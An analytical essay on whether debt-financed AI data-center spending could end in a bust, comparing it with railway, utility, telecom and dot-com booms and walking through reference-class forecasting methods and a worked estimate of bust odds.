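In a single week in November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value, according to Morningstar, though prices later recovered part of the loss. The Bank of England found that some hedge funds had amplified the fall by cutting their borrowing, but that the effects on other markets were limited. The financial system can therefore absorb a large, sudden loss on shares. No big AI borrower stopped paying, however, so there was no test of how the system would handle such a default.

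The optimistic view also fits some hyperscalers better than others. If OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle runs for five years, it averages $60 billion a year, more than a third of the cloud infrastructure revenue that Oracle forecasts for fiscal 2030. Alphabet or Amazon could lose a customer of that size and still pay for its data centers out of advertising or retail profits. Oracle has smaller profits from its other businesses, and it would still owe its landlords and bondholders.

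Even if the hyperscalers absorbed their losses, they would do it partly by buying less. Aldasoro and colleagues found that, across earlier investment booms in several countries, GDP growth was on average more than a percentage point lower in the year after a boom ended than during it. The sharpest slowdown followed the American technology boom of the 1990s, which was small relative to GDP. Bivens, in *AI briefing* for the Economic Policy Institute, similarly expects a bust to hurt the economy mainly by reducing stock-market wealth and capex. He thinks fragile financing could make the damage worse, but finds that risk much harder to assess.

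Pessimists argue that the contracts could fail together because they depend on the same few customers, even if each looks safe on its own. If OpenAI paid half of what it owes its four suppliers, they would lose $305 billion of expected revenue and need fewer chips and less space. Nvidia would sell less and might have to honor its guarantees. Neoclouds would default, and their lenders would sell used chips into a falling market, which would reduce the value of the collateral behind other loans.

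In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), its policy committee described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to another. It expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance. In the 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, it estimated that about half of a possible $5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending would come from outside finance, mostly debt. According to 赵 (2026), in *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险*, 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50% in May. Their answers also covered high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks, so the figure is weaker evidence about debt than it appears.

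The chain of defaults that pessimists describe would become a financial crisis only if the people holding the losses had to sell. Jay Cooke's depositors could withdraw their money at any time, but most private credit funds lock in their investors' money for four to eight years, so they can wait for a bad loan to recover. But 樊 reports that some funds that lend to smaller companies and let investors withdraw have been limiting withdrawals, and that investors are taking out more than they put in. Banks and hedge funds also depend on money that others can take back quickly.

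The evidence so far supports the optimists on the largest hyperscalers and the pessimists on Oracle, the neoclouds and the developers. It is still unclear how much of the weaker companies' debt is held by lenders that cannot wait for repayment.

Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is premature to say that AI poses a systemic risk like that of earlier credit booms. He wrote this in March 2026 and, according to 许, took the same position in a later podcast, after estimating the debt in project structures at $1.4 trillion. In 2007, subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit, backed about $2 trillion of securities. The sums are not far apart, but Hyperion's lenders depend on Meta, while the mortgage investors depended on households that often could not afford their payments. Van Nieuwerburgh wants companies to disclose who owns each project, who lent to it, who signed the lease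 and who guaranteed it, so that regulators can see how far the comparison holds.

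## How to choose and weight the reference classes

An analyst who compares AI financing with subprime mortgages will get a more alarming forecast than one who compares it with British railways, and both comparisons are defensible. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have developed several procedures for choosing past cases and turning them into a numerical forecast. They tested these procedures on films, conflicts, company sales and building projects rather than on investment booms, so the results apply only partly to AI.

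### The outside view, step by step

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Kahneman had seen this happen on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel, a story Flyvbjerg (2006) retells in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. The team members' estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. When then asked how long similar teams had needed, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on, finished eight years later, and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used.

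The expert knew the history when he wrote down his first estimate, but he did not use it until someone asked. Flyvbjerg's procedure requires forecasters to use such history. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, then arranges their outcomes from best to worst and decides where the new project belongs in that distribution.

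Planners first used the procedure on a real project in 2004, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £319 million. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes how reviewers compared the line with 46 completed rail projects. Half of such projects had overrun by at least 40%, which put the likely cost at £357 million. Limiting the risk of going over budget to 20% required £400 million.

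People who can bear different risks will therefore draw different budgets from the same distribution. A shareholder in an AI campus might plan around the middle of the class, while a lender, who gains nothing if the project does unusually well, should look at the worst outcomes.

Placing the project in the distribution still takes judgment, and judgment is usually optimistic. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky therefore proposed a correction in 1979, which pulls the forecaster's own estimate towards the average of the class:

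forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r measures how well the forecaster's past estimates matched the outcomes, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. In an example from Flyvbjerg and colleagues, planners expect a rail line to cost $4 billion, and the average for its reference class is $7 billion. If r is 0.6, the corrected forecast is $5.2 billion.

The correction matters a good deal for short-lived assets. Suppose a developer expects a campus to pay back in four years, similar projects took nine on average, and r is 0.4. The corrected forecast is seven years, which is longer than the accounting life of the chips. The correction's weak point is r, because few executives have forecast enough large projects for anyone to measure it.

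### Giving similar cases more weight

Flyvbjerg's procedure counts every project in the class equally. Other researchers have tried weighting past cases by how closely they resemble the new one.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Each expert listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar they were, and matched each outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator, rather than the expert, then derived the forecast from these lists. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgment. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, guessing would have been right 28% of the time in a companion study.

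Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Part of that gain may arise because people with such experience probably know more about conflicts anyway. Working together did not improve the experts' accuracy. For AI, the 60% result modestly supports consulting people who restructured telecom companies in 2002, provided they can also name a second analogy.

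*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests, one of them with private-equity investors. It compared a reference class of many investments with a few cases the investors already knew, and the reference class did better. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what is probably the same experiment. The investors forecast the return on a current investment by tracing the steps it had to complete, and their median forecast was about 50%. They then filled in a table comparing the investment with categories of similar ones. Their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments.

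The other test, described in *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013), forecast film revenue. Ordinary moviegoers read a short summary of the plot and stars of each of 19 new releases and rated how similar it was to earlier films. The researchers then averaged the earlier films' revenues, giving the more similar films more weight. Suppose the raters score three earlier films 8, 5 and 2 for similarity, and those films earned $40 million, $100 million and $200 million. The forecast is (8 × 40 + 5 × 100 + 2 × 200) ÷ 15, or about $81 million, compared with a simple average of about $113 million.

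These forecasts were on average twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard regression, and they were especially good at spotting films that would earn little. Nineteen films is a small sample, but the design has the advantage that the raters judged only resemblance, so they could not push the forecast towards a hit the way a studio executive who wants to make the film can. When McKinsey Quarterly asked the head of a major studio how many comparable films he typically used to forecast revenue, he said one, and that he had never used more than two.

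Both methods are harder to apply to AI than to films, because studios have recorded revenues for thousands of films, while only a handful of booms closely resemble this one. Anyone who rates AI's similarity to the Railway Mania already knows how the mania ended, which could bias the rating.

### Why no rule picks the class

Every procedure so far begins with finding similar cases. The philosopher Alan Hájek's 2007 paper, "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too", explains why that step cannot be made exact. Any event belongs to indefinitely many classes with different base rates, and the rules of probability don't determine which class to use. Hájek argues that some version of this problem arises for the main definitions of probability, including probability as a degree of belief, though people often think it arises only for those who define probability as a frequency.

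His solution is to treat probability as conditional from the start. The chance of an AI bust is well defined only once we specify a reference class, such as booms that need a physical buildout. An analyst who reports a number without naming the class has therefore left out part of the claim.

Different reference classes can give very different success rates. *The Outside View*, a book chapter on the method, gives the example of racehorses in a position to win the Triple Crown, a series of three American races. Nearly 90% of them succeeded up to 1950, but only three of twenty (15%) did afterwards, possibly because there were more foals and larger fields. A forecaster in 2008 had good reason to prefer the later period, but that reason came from knowledge of racing rather than from probability theory.

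In Flyvbjerg's data on infrastructure demand forecasts, the average error also depends on the type of project. Rail passenger numbers came in 51% below forecast on average, while road traffic came in 9.5% above. An AI campus belongs to neither class, and if its owner expects to rent out 1,000 racks, the adjusted forecast would be about 490 using the rail average and about 1,095 using the road average.

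Choosing the narrowest class does not help, because the narrowest class that contains the AI buildout has one member and no outcome yet.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that statistical tools can ease the problem of choosing a reference class when researchers have many forecasts to make at once, though these tools cannot settle a single case. In *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021) tested reference classes on 21,808 American companies from 1950 to 2019. For each company and year, they built a class of past companies that resembled it on one measure, then checked where the company's later sales growth fell within the class. If the classes are good, one company in ten should land in the bottom tenth of its class, one in ten in the next tenth,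 and so on.

Classes based on the change in a company's operating margin (its profit from operations as a share of sales) did best. Classes based on industry did worst over one, three and five years, but improved at ten. Sorting companies by sales, as Mauboussin and Callahan do, was clearly worse than the best method. Theising and colleagues suggest that margins reflect a lot about a company's competitive position.

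The test mainly rewards classes whose spread of outcomes is right on average. A class containing every company in the data would probably also score well, but it wouldn't show how one company differs from another. This result therefore may not be a good reason to avoid labels like "infrastructure" and "technology", even though they are roughly industries too.

Theising and colleagues' Amazon example shows the limits of a good reference class. In 2018, 43 analysts expected the company's sales to grow by 14% to 23% over the next year, which only about one to two in ten companies in its class had managed. Theising and colleagues advised the analysts to question their reasons. Amazon then grew by about 20%. Forecasts judged unlikely will sometimes come true, so one company cannot show whether the method works.

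### Three errors and how to avoid them

People are more likely to remember booms that crashed, so a sample drawn from memory can overstate the bust rate. Suppose half of all technology booms end in a bust, and people remember 20% of the busts but only 5% of the booms that ended quietly. Out of 200 booms, they will remember 20 busts and 5 others, and the bust rate will look like 80% instead of 50%. In other settings the error runs the other way. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that project managers easily recall similar projects that succeeded.

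The remedy is to set the inclusion rule without looking at how the booms ended, and then search for cases that meet it. A rule such as "builders spent more than 0.5% of GDP a year on the new technology" could apply to a boom in progress. Gildea's sample of about 200 booms is much better in this respect than a list of famous ones. It may still lean towards busts, because historians and newspapers write more about them. If booms that ended quietly were half as likely as busts to enter the records, the true odds of a bust would be 1.5 to 1 rather than 3 to 1, and the bust rate 60% rather than 75%.

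A small class also gives a wide range for the bust rate. The five famous cases give 38% to 96%, while 15 busts among 20 cases would give about 53% to 89%, and 150 among 200 about 69% to 80%. Theising and colleagues required at least 20 members in every class.

An analyst can therefore take the starting rate from the large sample and use the famous cases to work out how a bust happens and who bears the losses. Adding the famous cases to the large sample would be a mistake, since they are very probably in it already. Where only a few close cases exist, the correction formula applies again, and the small class's average should move most of the way towards the large class's average.

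Finally, analysts often choose the reference class after they have settled on an answer. Courtney and colleagues observe that people naturally fixate on the case that best supports what they already want to do. *The Outside View's Domain*, a forum post, mocks this habit with an imagined dialogue in which Plato argues that death must give way to life because sleep gives way to waking. When the other speaker objects that sleep and death are different, Plato accuses him of ignoring research on the outside view.

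It is harder for analysts to choose a class that suits their view if they write down the question, the matching feature and the rule for inclusion before looking up any outcomes. They could also describe each boom by its financing, competition and asset life, remove the names and dates, and ask people outside the project to rate how similar each one is to AI. The simplest check is to rerun the forecast with the class an opponent would choose. If an optimist's class gives 40% and a pessimist's gives 85%, readers should see both.

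### A separate class for each question

A precedent can be good for one question and poor for another. The table lists the features that matter most, with figures from the earlier cases.

| Case | Useful life | Financing | Demand | Competition | Fall in prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | generations | shares paid for in instalments | strong on old lines, weak on new ones | rival lines and branches | revenue per mile down 27% in three years |
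| American railroads | about 40 years for track | mostly bonds | thin on the long western lines | parallel lines | freight rates roughly halved by the 1890s |
| Electric utilities | decades for cables, four years for some early turbines | bonds, then layers of holding-company debt | paying customers from the start | local monopolies | household price down 32% in 1898, by the company's choice |
| Telecom fiber | decades for cable, less for lasers | high-yield bonds and vendor loans | doubling yearly, far below forecasts | twenty carriers in Chicago alone | lease prices down 70% in two years |
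| Dot-coms | little to reuse | venture capital and shares | growing, but sellers lost money | many startups | heavy discounts from the start |
| Apollo | mostly single use | taxes | one buyer | none | no market price |
| AI buildout | about four to six years for chips, decades for buildings | companies' own cash, with a growing share of debt | above supply in late 2026 | five hyperscalers and the neoclouds | rents on older chips still high |

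**Revenue timing.** How long revenue takes to arrive matters only relative to how long the asset lasts, so assets should be matched by useful life. Buildings and grid connections belong in one class with buried cable and railway embankments, and chips belong in another with lasers and Insull's early turbines. An analyst who wanted a larger class for chips could add other short-lived equipment that owners rent out, such as the mainframe computers of the 1960s and 1970s. The turbines earned back their cost because demand was already waiting when they started running, so the useful forecast for chips is how heavily they will be used in their first two or three years.

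Overbuilding happens when rivals build for the same customers while each dollar buys more capacity every year. Fiber meets both conditions, and railways meet the first. Electric utilities don't match because each had its city to itself, and Apollo doesn't match because it had one buyer. Electrification is therefore weak evidence that AI companies will not build too much, since it lacked the main cause of overbuilding, which is competition for the same customers.

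Who loses money depends on the contracts, so comparisons used to forecast losses should have similar financing and be chosen separately for each layer of the industry. Hyperion's bonds and guarantees, for example, resemble the debts of Insull's group, while neoclouds are closer to the telecom carriers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, which draws on the study of asset prices, similarly argues that analysts should judge bubble risk separately for chips, cloud services, data centers, model developers and applications, because one layer can have solid earnings while another depends on hopes for the distant future.

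Some features of AI have no match in the table. DeLong's *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots* lists six familiar aspects of the boom, including swindlers, wasteful overbuilding and investment that benefits society but not the investors, and six new ones. The most important new one for a forecast is that near-monopolies are investing defensively. DeLong thinks Google and Microsoft, which already earn enormous profits, are spending on AI partly because they fear that a rival with a better model would take those profits away.

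A railway company in 1846 built a line to earn money from it, but a company that builds data centers to protect an older business may accept poor returns on them for years and still consider them worthwhile. This makes overbuild more likely than the railway and fiber cases suggest, and defaults less likely, since the older business can cover the debt. DeLong also expects most of the gains to go to users, because competition will keep prices low.

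### A worked estimate of the odds of a bust

In Warren and Gildea's summary of the 200 booms, three in four ended in a bust, so the starting odds of a bust are 3 to 1. An analyst can multiply these odds by a factor for each feature of AI, as in the OpenAI example. The factor is the share of busts that had the feature divided by the share of other booms that had it.

Two features stand out. Paying demand has so far kept pace with capacity, which should lower the odds. Companies are also relying more on outside debt, which should raise them. The example uses a factor of 0.5 for demand and 1.5 for debt:

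3 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

Odds of 2.25 to 1 are a probability of 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or about 69%.

**Both factors are assumptions**, because nobody has published a count of how many of the 200 booms had either feature. The following example uses imaginary counts to show what the factors would mean. Of the 200 booms, 150 ended in busts and 50 did not. If paying demand had kept pace in 30% of the busts and 60% of the others, that would leave 45 busts and 30 others, or 1.5 to 1. If heavy outside debt was also present in 60% of those 45 busts and 40% of those 30 others, 27 busts and 12 others would remain, so 69% of the remaining booms would have ended in busts.

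The next table varies both assumptions.

| Demand factor | No adjustment for debt (1) | Debt factor 1.5 | Debt factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (demand is no evidence) | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 43% | 53% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 31% | 38% |

With the debt factor at 1.5, the probability of a bust drops below one half only if the demand factor is under about 0.22. That means demand from paying customers would have to be at least four and a half times as common among booms that ended well as among busts.

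The famous cases help estimate how often busts had paying customers beforehand. British railways and electric utilities had them, while many American railroads and most fiber carriers did not. If half of all busts had paying customers, the demand factor is at least 0.5, even if every boom that ended well had them too. The lowest possible estimate would then be 60% without other favorable evidence. But two cases out of four are also consistent with a true share of 15%, so an optimist can reasonably use a factor of 0.25 or lower.

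The Railway Mania and the dot-com boom weaken the case for the debt factor, because both collapsed without much debt. Debt clearly made the American railroad, Insull and telecom busts more damaging, but it may affect who loses more than whether prices fall. An analyst who thinks so should leave the factor at 1 and use the evidence on debt for the question about losses.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the two features are independent among busts and among other booms, which may not be true. Lenders are more willing to finance builders who already have customers, so debt may be less of a warning sign when demand is strong. Multiplying by the full 1.5 would then overstate the risk.

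The starting odds are uncertain too. Sample size alone leaves them anywhere from 69% to 80%, which gives final answers between 62% and 76%. If the records miss half of the booms that ended quietly, the starting odds fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and the final answer falls to 53%.

"Bust" here means a fall in share prices, so the result does not give the probability that data centers fail to earn back their cost. It also has no date attached. The chance of a fall of more than 58%, which was about 38% at the starting odds, becomes about 35%. An analyst can revise the result as evidence arrives. For example, chip rents might drop sharply while new campuses were opening. If such a drop were three times as common before busts as in other booms, the odds of a bust would become 6.75 to 1, or 87%.

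### Inferring expectations from the spending itself

An analyst can also ask what the companies must believe to spend this much, since they know more about their customers than any outsider does, instead of relying on historical comparisons. A café owner's brother might similarly infer how well she expects the café to do from her decision to mortgage her house.

Wachter and Wachter turn this into arithmetic. Before the boom, in 2022, the five hyperscalers spent $155 billion. If that only replaced worn-out assets, and the assets last four years, the companies owned about $620 billion of them. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend an estimated $2,452 billion. In the model, a company that becomes m times as productive wants m times as much capital. It replaces a quarter of its old assets in the first year and buys the extra capital, then replaces a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next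 three years:

2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m]

Solving for m gives 2.7, the productivity jump implied by the companies' spending. The result is not very sensitive to chip life, with m at 2.3 if the assets last six years and 3.0 if they last three. It also depends on spending in 2027, for which no company has given a total. If that spending matched 2026, m would be about 2.4.

They repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The results are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle's figure is a reason for caution because the method implies that Oracle has the best news about AI, when Oracle, with the least cash and the largest relative bet, may simply be taking the most risk.

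Wachter and Wachter say that the calculation identifies the jump managers believe in, not whether it has happened. They give two reasons the belief could be wrong. Managers can share the same excessive optimism, as they did during the fiber buildout. And when companies expect the winner to take most of the market, each may sensibly invest as if it will win, so that together they build more than the market can use. But they also note that cautious managers, or companies that want to keep prices high, would invest less than the technology justifies.

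Telecom shows how the same formula can fail. If American carriers' capex grew at a steady rate from 1995 to 2000 and the assets lasted ten years, the spending from 1997 to 2000 would have implied a productivity jump of about 30%. But by 2002 capex had fallen almost to its 1995 level.

Warren and Gildea selected all 200 booms in their sample for heavy spending, so it was present whether or not a boom ended in a bust. Heavy spending today therefore multiplies the odds of a bust by a factor close to 1, which barely changes them. The forecast can change much only if today's builders know something that the railway directors and fiber carriers did not.

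The model's scenarios for 2028 to 2030 also leave out the possibility that the first productivity jump turns out to be a mistake, which is the outcome an investor most wants to know about. They include zero, one or two further jumps, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. These probabilities assume a 50% chance of a new jump in each of two years, chosen because it represents the greatest uncertainty. For later years, the model uses a 4% annual chance, inferred from share prices. That is reasonable for studying economic growth, but it would be circular to use the model to argue that share prices are not too high.

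Courtney and colleagues advise executives to rely on a model when they understand what produces success well enough to write confident if-then statements, and on past cases when they don't. McDonald's can use a model to choose the site of a new American restaurant because it knows how traffic, rents and nearby competitors affect sales.

By that test, a model should override the base rate for a data center with a fifteen-year lease to a financially strong tenant. The rent, debt payments and running costs are known, so the history of technology booms adds little beyond evidence about the risk that the tenant fails. Information from the companies also predicts their capex over the next year better than history does, since plans already under way largely determine it. Wachter and Wachter's approach is useful for questions without precedent, such as how much GDP would grow if the companies are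 right. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes of this kind, and the growth of the leading AI developers has already been one.

Forecasts of whether capacity built for 2028 and later will pay off should still rest mostly on the base rate. Nobody can yet make reliable if-then predictions about chip rental prices in those years, and the builders have the same reasons for optimism that builders had in earlier booms.

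In Wachter and Wachter's model, the AI sector's yearly output rises from about $870 billion before the boom to $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027. If AI companies' results approach that growth, and chip rents hold up as the new campuses open, the companies' expectations will deserve more weight than the record of past booms. British railway investors could have made a similar check in 1848, when the new lines were opening and revenue per mile had fallen by more than a quarter.
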